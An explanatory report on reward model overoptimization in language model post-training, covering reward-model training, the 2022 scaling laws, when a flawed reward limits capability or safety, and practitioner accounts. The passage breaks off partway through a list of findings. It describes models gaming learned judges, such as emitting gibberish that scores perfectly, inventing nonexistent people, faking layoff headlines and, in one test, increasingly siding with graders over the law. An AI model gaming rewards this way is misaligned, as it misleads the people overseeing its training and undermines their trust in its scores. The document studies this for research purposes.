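# Reward model overoptimization as a limit on frontier post-training

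## How learned rewards are used in training and how they come to be over-optimized

Reward model overoptimization is a failure in the training of language models. Developers tune a model against a learned measure of answer quality, and past some point the score keeps rising while actual quality stalls or falls. They use a learned measure because no program can check whether an answer is good for most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as advice, a summary, or an explanation of a contract. Developers therefore train a second model to score answers, and further training amplifies that model's mistakes. OpenAI researchers charted the effect with human raters in 2020 and fitted curves to it in 2022, on models far smaller than today's. It is less clear whether overoptimization still limits training at the leading laboratories, because there are now more remedies and the laboratories publish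 little about the rewards they use.

### One training run

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Post-training is all the training that follows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure behind InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. Many later experiments copy this procedure.

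OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning, training the base model on about 13,000 prompts to imitate example answers written by a team of 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, wrote answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy's weights to make answers with better-than-expected scores more likely and the others less likely. This cycle repeats many times without anyone needing to read the answers, which keeps costs down but also means that scoring errors can go unnoticed.

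The gain was large enough that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Imitation learning uses a fixed set of training answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy produces its own. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score text that is less and less like the text it was trained on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this distribution shift among the method's central problems. To guard against it, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy. The average of that logarithm over the current policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance between the two policies. It is zero before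 training begins, and most research on overoptimization uses it to measure how far the optimization has gone.

### From human comparisons to a score

To turn rankings into numbers, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the formula gives the probability that a labeler prefers A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

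Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The predicted probability that a labeler picks A is then 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeler's actual choice. If the labeler picked A, the loss is 0.31 and the update pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeler picked B, the loss is 1.31 and the update pulls the scores together almost three times as strongly. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. A single score in isolation therefore carries no information about whether an answer is good.

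A reward model can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other and still have a bias that people don't share. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On news articles, which it had not been trained on, their 6.7-billion-parameter model matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, while labelers matched one another 66.9% of the time. The researchers also had labelers improve summaries with small edits. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model favoured the improved version in only 62.6% of cases, against 76.4% for people, which showed a bias towards length. A bias of that size hardly matters while the policy writes ordinary summaries, but it can matter a great deal under reinforcement learning, which pushes the policy towards anything that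 raises the score.

Scoring reward models of this sort are one of three kinds of reward now in use, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares. A rubric judge is a language model that grades an answer against a written list of criteria, and its verdicts are combined into one reward. A verifier is a program that checks the output, for example by running tests on code or matching a mathematical answer against the known solution. (The literature often calls a rubric judge a "verifier" too.) According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but need preference data and are opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. Scoring reward models and rubric judges are both learned rewards, and training can exploit errors in either.

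### Overoptimization and its neighbours

Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on. The gold reward is the quality that score is meant to represent or, in experiments, a stronger measure of that quality. Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

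*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates over-optimization with a toy example. A model writes one answer 49% of the time, a second 49% and a third 2%, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that happens to favour the third answer, which therefore gets the highest reward. This flaw would go unnoticed at first, because the model almost never writes the third answer and the proxy correctly ranks the two common ones. Optimization multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its reward, so with enough optimization the third answer becomes more likely than either of the others.

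Over-optimization looks similar to ordinary overfitting on a graph but has a different cause. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model will therefore miss the problem. Lambert describes one check that can catch it, from work at Anthropic in 2022. The researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each, one for training the policy and the other for testing it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This check can still miss errors that both reward models share. For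 example, if the labelers behind both halves overrate long answers, both reward models will too.

Noisy labels are a separate problem. Labelers make mistakes and disagree, which makes the reward model's estimate of their preferences less accurate, but collecting more labels averages out much of this noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added noise that changed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels and found that the attainable gold reward still grew with the amount of data in much the same way. Overoptimization also occurs in experiments with noiseless labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that even when the reward model fits the observed comparisons well, training selects a policy because it maximizes the estimated reward, including its errors, so a good fit offers little protection.

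Reward hacking is a broader term than overoptimization, covering any behaviour that earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This includes tricking a program such as a test suite, where no learned score is involved. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats overoptimization as part of this subject.

### The 2022 measurement

Tracking how quality rises and then falls takes many human judgments, because the differences are small and the policy has to be tested at many stages. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the "gold" reward, treating its scores as the truth. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and always labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held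 back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the gold reward, which can't be observed in a real training run, as the policy moved away from its starting point.

They optimized against the proxy in two ways, best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL distance from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats (units of natural logarithm) when n is 1,000. They ran PPO mostly without the KL penalty.

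Under both methods, the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues wrote their curves in terms of its square root, d. They set the initial gold reward to zero. The constants α and β differ between the two methods.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
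| Distance at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/4β | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The first row was fitted, and the others follow from it by calculus. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β, and substituting that value into the curve gives the height. A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but by the paper's own formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Best-of-n selection loses all its gain at twice its peak distance, while the reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

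The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, and they noted that it cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

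α governs how steeply quality rises at first, and β how quickly the rise turns into a loss. As the proxy reward model grew, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning a single α served for reward models of every size, and only β shrank as they got bigger. Since the peak lies at e^(α/β − 1), a modest drop in β moves it a long way: if α/β goes from 2 to 3, the policy can travel 2.7 times as far before quality turns down.

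More preference data helped too. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons gave considerably better results. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues studied this dependence with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the highest attainable gold reward grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about a quarter. Plain log M fitted their smallest proxy almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is less certain than the broad finding of steeply diminishing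 returns. Their theory also implies that the sensible KL budget grows only with log M, so each tenfold increase in data allows the same fixed amount of additional optimization.

Counterintuitively, a larger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors any faster than a smaller one. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, both very small by current standards, which is too little evidence to extend the result to frontier models.

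### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Gao and colleagues worked through the simplest case of an imperfect proxy, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for favorable noise, in proportion to their variances. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold reward. Under these assumptions the gold reward can never go down, but it did in the experiment, so independent noise alone cannot explain the decline.

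Gao and colleagues suggest that optimization pushes the policy toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model learns to favor length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in the training data, at lengths where adding more makes them worse. Gao and colleagues mention seeing this in other experiments. They attribute α mostly to the noise effect and β mostly to this extrapolation failure, which would explain why larger and more robust reward models have a smaller β. This is their interpretation of the fits, and they ran no experiment that separates the two causes.

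In a synthetic experiment, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*) trained policies from three model families against proxy reward models of matched accuracy and evaluated them with two gold models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward did not reflect better quality, and the gold reward levelled off. Neither proxy could verify facts. One gave higher scores to confident, specific claims, and the policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent people and things in 97% to 100% of test questions. The other rewarded displays of diligence, and its policies learned to deflect factual questions, doing so in 67% to 98% of cases. Since the two proxies were equally accurate but produced opposite faults, a reward model's accuracy score may reveal little about how a policy trained on it will fail.

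### What the synthetic gold model leaves out

The gold reward in these experiments is the score of a larger reward model, which can itself be wrong. One sample prompt is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 sampling returned the correct answer, "A sponge", while best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored higher, 0.55 to 0.48. The curves measure how far a small model drifts from a larger one of the same family, so they miss errors that the two share, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They add that their design leaves out a second mismatch, between the answers real labelers choose and the ones they would want on reflection. Their models were also not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their scaling laws might break down for models that are.

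In at least one early case, quality as judged by people also rose and then fell as optimization increased. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved under light optimization but got worse as it increased, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. This is better evidence that the effect exists than any gold-model experiment, but it covers one task and one reward model, with too few points to test a formula.

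The same rise and fall also appears in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve d(α − β log d) fits these methods well, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall looks general, but this particular formula may not be.

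The 2022 study kept each reward model fixed throughout a run, but developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for the possible benefit. They split a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and assumed that α and β stay the same and that the distances simply add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), for a total of d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k more than a single long run. They tested neither assumption. The formula must fail beyond some k, because it predicts unlimited gains as k grows, but they had no data on where. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later ran four rounds with a simulated gold model and found that overoptimization decreased but did not disappear.

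## What it means for a flawed reward to be a binding constraint

Every learned reward has errors, even after retraining, but those errors don't necessarily hold back the leading laboratories. A laboratory may run out of computing power before the errors matter, or its base model may fail at the task under any reward. A flawed reward is a binding constraint only if its flaws make the result worse. The term comes from constrained optimization, the mathematics of getting the best result within fixed limits.

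A limit is binding if relaxing it would improve the result. A baker with enough flour for 100 loaves but oven time for only 60 can't bake more bread by buying flour, so oven time is the binding limit. The improvement from one more unit of a resource is called its shadow price, which for the flour is zero. In practice, relaxing almost any limit helps a little, so it is more useful to define the binding constraint as the limit whose relaxation would improve the result much more than relaxing any other.

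*Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021), a development economics paper, argues that a lack of skills is a binding constraint only when skills are scarcer than the other things an economy needs. Workers in the Mexican state of Chiapas had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker. But they earned 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, and differences in school quality did not explain the gap. More schooling alone would not have closed this earnings gap. Likewise, a reward can be visibly bad without being what limits the model.

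### A worked example

In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, gold reward equals d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward peaks at about 5.0 when d = e³, or about 20. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak rises to about 10.9 and moves to d = e⁴, or about 55.

| Distance d | Gold reward with β = 0.25 | Gold reward with β = 0.2 |
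|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 2.61 | 2.89 |
| 10 | 4.24 | 5.39 |
| 20 | 5.02 | 8.02 |
| 55 | −0.10 | 10.92 |

When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root, d, therefore grew roughly in proportion to steps, so doubling d takes about twice as much training.

Suppose compute runs out at d = 2. Doubling the training would add 0.96 to the gold reward, while using the better reward model would add 0.07, so compute is the binding constraint. At d = 20, the reward model is the binding constraint. More training against the same reward model adds nothing and soon lowers the gold reward, while the better reward model adds 3.0 with no extra training.

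The run that stops at d = 10 is harder to classify. It reaches about 4.2 and would gain 0.8 from twice as much training or 1.2 from the better reward model. Both the amount of training and the reward model limit it, and which one a developer should improve first depends on the resources each improvement requires. Improving both adds 3.8, nearly twice the sum of the separate gains, because a better reward makes extra training more useful.

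Improving the reward can therefore turn a reward-limited run into a compute-limited one. At d = 20 with β = 0.2, the run scores 8.0 and needs about 2.7 times as much training to reach its new peak. A laboratory in that position would be right to say it was short of compute, even though its reward had been the obstacle a few months earlier.

Aouad and colleagues combine the two limits in a model where the largest possible gain in gold reward is proportional to √min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}. K is the KL distance the developer allows, M is the number of preference comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller term sets the ceiling, so more data can't raise it when K is smaller. When the logarithm is smaller, more optimization can't raise the ceiling and may cause overoptimization. Their experiments tested only the data-limited case, by selecting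 or reweighting existing answers without training a policy. Real training probably has a wider range where both limits matter than a strict minimum allows, as the run at d = 10 suggests.

### Limiting capability and limiting safety

The example treats quality as one number, but a flawed reward can do two kinds of damage. It is capability-limiting if it caps the quality that training can reach, and safety-limiting if it makes the trained model unsafe to release or trust.

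A reward can limit capability without limiting safety. Suppose a developer trains a model to summarize contracts, sees quality level off, and keeps the best version. The summaries are harmless but no better than they were a month earlier.

A model can also get better at its tasks while caring more about whatever is grading it. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a test for this, in which researchers trained two copies of one model on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) while EU law requires ordinary for-loops. The other read the opposite. The difference in how often the two copies wrote in a given style measures how far the model sides with the grader against the law. Across successive checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3, a reasoning model, the model increasingly sided with the grader. The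 invented graders scored verifiable tasks, so this is evidence about reward hacking in general but weak evidence about learned rewards in particular. A conflict over loop syntax is also far from real harm, but the result shows how a worrying trend could develop during a run that looks successful by its own measures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise holds that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like a collapse in performance, and that shortcuts can generalize into deception.

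A reward flaw that makes a model unsafe can also limit its capability, because a developer may stop training early to avoid the safety failures. Suppose that, on the illustrative curve with β = 0.25, the model begins to fail safety checks beyond d = 12. A careful developer stops there, at a gold reward of about 4.5, which is 0.5 below the peak. A less careful developer keeps training and gets a more capable but less trustworthy model.

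### Hard cases

Some developers routinely stop training early, so they never see a failure. *EvalStop* (2026) describes software for shared computing clusters that monitors the evaluation scores of reinforcement learning jobs, halts a job after a set number of consecutive declines, and keeps the best checkpoint. A team using it would never release a degraded model and might believe that overoptimization isn't a problem. But if the scores fell because the reward had stopped tracking quality, the reward still limited capability. Unused compute is a clue that this happened, because in a compute-limited run scores would still be rising when the budget ran out. It isn't conclusive, since a badly tuned learning algorithm can also make scores fall. Rerunning the job with a better reward would distinguish a flawed reward from a badly tuned algorithm.

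OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* recounts how an over-generous reward for one personality setting made the company's models fond of goblin metaphors, a habit that no drop in evaluation scores revealed. Because the habit didn't lower benchmark scores or endanger anyone, it limited neither capability nor safety. But it shows that a reward flaw can pass through a laboratory's checks, and a dangerous habit might pass through them too.

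Sometimes a policy games a reward and later training undoes the damage. Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a newsletter post, reports a 2023 talk in which John Schulman, a co-author of the 2022 scaling study, cited repetitive answers as a sign of over-optimization. Human raters will probably reject such answers in the next round of comparisons, so the next reward model can correct the fault. If quality then climbs past its old peak, the gamed reward delayed progress but was not the binding constraint. A developer might instead drop the reward and train on coding problems that a verifier can check. Coding would improve, but the quality of the model's advice might stay where the gamed reward left it. Anyone claiming that the reward is binding therefore has to say which kind of quality it limits.

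Scores can also rise while people like the model less. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical questions against a strong rubric judge. A panel of frontier models judging by the rubric preferred the trained model to its base model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the panel preferred the base model on 78.4%. If the rubric-free verdicts are right, training against this reward made the model worse rather than just limiting its improvement. But a rubric may capture medical content that a general impression misses, in which case some of the 78.4% reflects the judges' taste. The judges were also language models, and patients might have chosen differently. User preference isn't a perfect gold reward either, because people can enjoy flattery that serves them badly.

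The hardest case is a limit that a developer spends a lot of money and compute to remove. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats reward quality as one of several competing uses of a roughly fixed compute budget, alongside model size, search and learning. Learned graders that score intermediate reasoning steps can help, but running them takes compute away from the other uses. Adding labels can also be expensive. Under Aouad and colleagues' upper bound, a developer with 10,000 labeled answers relevant to each prompt would need about 69,000 to raise the ceiling by 10%. A laboratory that spends this much may never see its quality curve turn down, but the reward could still be its tightest constraint. The reward binds if the laboratory could train a much better model with the money and compute that cheap, good rewards would save.

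### Evidence that would settle the question

Santos and Hani look for four signs that a factor is a binding constraint, adapted from earlier work on economic growth. The factor's price is high, outcomes change when its supply changes, firms try to work around the shortage, and firms that need little of it thrive. They call the last sign "Camels and Hippos" because where water is scarce, one would expect camels, which need little of it, rather than hippos, which need a lot. All four signs have counterparts in post-training, and safety requires two more tests.

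| Test | Evidence that the reward binds | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Train longer on the same reward | Independent measures of quality stall or fall as the reward rises | Independent measures keep rising until the budget runs out |
| Improve the reward and keep training fixed | Quality rises by more than the same money would buy elsewhere | Quality barely changes |
| Price | Developers spend heavily on labels and judges, and would gain from spending more | Cheap rewards work about as well as expensive ones |
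| Workarounds | Developers favour tasks with verifiers even where users want other things | Developers keep using learned rewards when they have good alternatives |
| Camels and hippos | Skills that depend on learned rewards lag behind skills that verifiers can check | Both kinds of skill improve at similar rates |
| Safety during training | Unsafe behaviour grows with optimization and shrinks when developers correct the reward | Unsafe behaviour stays flat or has another cause |
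| Safety at release | Developers delay, restrict or withdraw a model because of behaviour the reward taught it | Developers release on schedule and outside testers find no such behaviour |

The first two tests give the strongest evidence about capability, since they involve changing one thing and observing the result, but outsiders can rarely run them on a frontier model. Outsiders can more easily see price, workarounds and differences between skills, but each has other possible explanations. For example, a laboratory may favour coding because customers pay for it, and mathematics may improve quickly because progress is easy to measure. Two or three of these signs together would be stronger evidence than any one alone.

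To measure quality independently of the training judge, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests the policy every 20 training steps on unfamiliar prompts and has both that judge and a stronger one from a different model family grade each answer. The signal is that the two scores diverge during training, which a constant bias in either judge can neither cause nor hide. A widening gap doesn't by itself show that the reward limits capability, because when the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, the gap widens while quality keeps improving. The better evidence of a limit on capability is that the stronger judge's scores have stopped rising.

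Improving the reward has to mean making it better in general, not just patching one known fault. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL distance and win rate but did not reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse. That result doesn't show that a generally better reward would also fail to reduce overoptimization.

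### Where people are talking past each other

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy over-optimized no more than a smaller one, whereas *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* tries to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. Gao's result concerns capability, while much of the survey is about deception and the manipulation of evaluators, which are safety problems. Both claims could be true, just as a chatbot's benchmark scores can rise while it flatters its users.

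The cost of labels causes similar confusion. Two developers may describe the same training process differently, one saying that fresh labels have solved overoptimization and the other that labels are the largest item in the budget.

However, some of the disagreement remains even when both sides are talking about capability. Interconnects predicted in 2023 that bigger models would suffer less from over-optimization. The survey argues that stronger optimization drives policies into regions that the reward scores inaccurately, and that greater capability makes this worse. Deciding between these predictions would require training large models for longer against a fixed reward while independent judges track output quality.

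## What practitioners report about how fast learned rewards are gamed

No leading laboratory appears to have published results from a long training run against a fixed reward in which independent judges tracked quality. The nearest substitute is the accounts of people who train models, who disagree widely on how long a developer can optimize against a learned reward. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has put the limit for a language-model judge at 10 or 20 training steps. Kyle Corbitt, who trains custom models for companies, lets some runs go on for a few thousand. They have different tasks in mind, and a "step" can mean very different amounts of training.

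### Karpathy's warnings

Karpathy posted *RLHF is just barely RL* in August 2024, a few months after leaving OpenAI. He imagined DeepMind training AlphaGo, its Go program, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind InstructGPT. Labelers would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, a reward model would learn to imitate their judgments, and the program would learn to reach positions that the reward model scores highly. Karpathy expected this to fail for two reasons. A position people like isn't necessarily a winning one, and the program would soon find odd positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that score very well.

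He said language models do the same. A model may start answering many prompts with something like "The the the the the the", which the reward model for some reason rates as excellent. A developer can add those answers to the reward model's training data, but training then produces other nonsense that scores well. He wrote that a developer can therefore run only "a few hundred/thousand steps" before having to stop.

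He still thought RLHF was worth doing, partly because people find it much easier to pick the best of several poems than to write one. Willison (2024), a software developer, excerpted the post on his blog, including the line "you can't even run RLHF for too long" but not the range of steps or the conclusion that RLHF was worth doing.

Part of the post is now out of date. Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown full reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), he described training against automatically verifiable rewards as the major new stage of that year. His 2024 list of tasks without an objective reward included rewriting Java code in Python, which developers can check with tests. It also included summarizing an article and telling a joke, which are still as hard to check as they were then.

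Karpathy gave the much shorter limit in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that training against a language-model judge that gives partial credit for unfinished solutions may work for "maybe 10 steps or 20 steps" but not for 100 or 1,000. He also described his own team training a model against a judge that graded its solutions to problems. The reward suddenly jumped to 100% for solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". He didn't say how many steps this took or how large the judge was, so the story is better evidence that judges can be exploited this way than that it happens after 10 or 20 steps.

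He was less sure about current practice, saying of the labs, "who knows what they're doing now". He thought repeatedly patching a judge would probably make new exploits harder to find, but he wasn't certain.

### The slower failure that Lambert describes

*Lecture 9* of the post-training course by Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, describes a recurring pattern in RLHF runs. Training reward keeps climbing, while evaluations of what developers care about peak and then decline. Lambert doesn't say how many steps this takes. His slides plot the pattern against KL distance, using curves from Gao and colleagues and from Anthropic, and he names the KL penalty as the main way to control it in practice. He reports from practice that the published pattern is familiar in ordinary work, but he adds no new measurements.

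The failure Lambert describes is harder to notice than the one Karpathy describes. Anyone who reads the outputs can see "dhdhdhdh", but people training a model whose answers get slightly longer and slightly less useful each day may have no specific incident to report. Anecdotes therefore probably overrepresent sudden, absurd exploits.

Developers sometimes act on the slower kind. Lambert notes that the team behind Olmo 3, an open model, released a checkpoint with better mathematics, code and reasoning scores instead of the ones that did best on chat benchmarks graded by language models. That was a trade between skills, and it doesn't show that chat quality had started to fall.

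In *The RLVR Revolution*, a July 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Lambert also said that whenever he checks in with people at the leading laboratories, they tell him they still use human preference data, though he doesn't know how much they gain from it. This account is second-hand and more than a year old, but it is a reason to doubt that verifiers had simply replaced learned rewards at the frontier.

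### Practitioners who say they can manage it

No named practitioner or laboratory appears to claim outright that the problem is solved. Corbitt comes closest. He founded OpenPipe, a reinforcement learning company that the cloud provider CoreWeave bought in 2025, and now leads CoreWeave's serverless training team. He explained how his team works with a customer in *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

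The team first writes down what the customer considers a good answer, and a judge model scores a batch of outputs against that description. The customer reads some of the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs, and the team rewrites the judge's instructions where the customer disagrees. The team then trains for 30 or 40 steps and reads outputs again, because a trick that earns high reward usually appears by then. They repeat this loop three to eight times, and only after that let training run until it plateaus, which takes a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Corbitt said that with this routine "we don't really have an issue with reward hacking", and he answered "not really" when asked whether any case had been hard to diagnose or fix.

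Corbitt's own example of reward hacking comes from an early test on Hacker News, a technology site where users vote on links. He collected about 100,000 stories, trained a reward model to predict a story's votes from its title and text, and trained a policy to write titles. For about 100 steps, the predicted score rose slowly as the policy learned the site's conventions, such as capitalizing only the first word. Then the average jumped from around 3 to around 180 because the policy was giving every story the same headline, saying that Google had laid off 75% of its workforce. He added a second judge that gave a zero to any title the story didn't support, and the training then went smoothly.

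Corbitt's longest runs last a few hundred to a few thousand steps, the same range Karpathy gave in 2024. Karpathy said developers have to stop there because the policy starts gaming the reward, whereas Corbitt stops because training has levelled off. If he is watching for a plateau in the judge's score, it would fit either explanation, since quality may have peaked earlier. His real safeguard is the customer who reads the outputs. He argues that a policy uses a successful trick as often as it can, so even a small sample will show it. That is convincing for the layoffs headline, but less so for faults a reader can't see, such as the plausible details about nonexistent people that Wang, Du and colleagues' policies learned to invent.

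Karpathy and Corbitt disagree about whether patching ever finishes. Karpathy said there is "an infinity of adversarial examples", while in Corbitt's experience a policy eventually "runs out of things to reward hack on" and does the task. Both could be right about their own cases. Corbitt's customers mostly want small models for narrow jobs such as customer support, where there are fewer ways for a useless answer to score highly. He usually trains LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original model untouched, and these may also limit how far the policy can move from that model.

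Corbitt doesn't extend his claim to the largest models. His runs cost between a few dozen and a few hundred dollars, so he can fix the judge and start again. A laboratory that finds a flaw at the end of a run costing hundreds of millions may have to leave the correction for its next model. He suspects that frontier reward hacks are still fairly easy to detect, but he doesn't train frontier models, so this is a guess. He also sells reinforcement learning, which gives him a reason to describe it as easy to control.

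A practitioner's blog post, *The Reward Model is the Bottleneck* (2026), is more pessimistic about the same facts. It lists length, imitation of favoured styles and flattery as the usual exploits, and concludes that the problem "is not going away" and that developers are only getting better at managing it. The post names no models and gives no training curves, so it deserves little weight as evidence. It recommends tracking the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data throughout a run, because accuracy drops once the policy starts exploiting the reward model. But that accuracy can't change if the reward model and the held-out comparisons both stay the same, so the check works only if someone keeps adding fresh comparisons between the current policy's answers.

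### The Rufus-Air recipe

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a September technical report from Amazon, is the fullest recent public account. It describes the post-training of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. After supervised fine-tuning, the team ran seven stages of reinforcement learning, each starting from the previous stage's model. The stages covered reasoning, competitive coding, instruction following, general tool use, software work in a terminal, web search and, at the end, RLHF against a scoring reward model.

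The team put RLHF last to shorten the time the model trains against a gameable reward. The reasoning and coding stages go first because verifiers score them, which makes their rewards hard to game. For the preference reward, the team judged that the risk of hacking "is real".

Changing the order of the stages doesn't by itself shorten the training against a reward model. Each stage trains against its own reward, so a stage with 29 iterations against a reward model has 29 wherever it is placed. Putting RLHF last can help in other ways: the model already has most of its skills, so the stage can be brief, and no later stage builds on a policy that has learned to game the reward. The drawback is that no later stage can train out a bad habit before release. Chang and colleagues tested one part of the order and found that instruction following improved more after the reasoning stage than straight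 after supervised fine-tuning. They report no trial of RLHF in an earlier position. Earlier experiments and the compute budget shaped the whole order, which they describe as one that worked, without claiming it was the best.

Language-model judges also scored parts of two earlier stages, web search and instruction following. The instruction-following stage ran for 90 steps, well past Karpathy's 10 or 20, and the team "saw no serious hacking". They explain that following instructions is close to what the model already does, which leaves little room to game the judge. Scores on IFBench, which uses programs to check constraints, rose from 63.8 to 77.8, which independently supports the team's report. But programs checked all the constraints in about half of the training prompts, so this was a mild test of the judge. The reward was still rising when the stage reached its step limit, so the run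 doesn't show when hacking would have begun.

For the RLHF stage, the team used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, and tried several sources of prompts. They report three negative findings:

- Training on the unfiltered prompts of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, noticeably damaged other skills, especially coding and instruction following. The team then removed examples with missing or degenerate responses, which left 75,815 of 112,052.
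- HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, had prompts that the reward model couldn't score consistently. Reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
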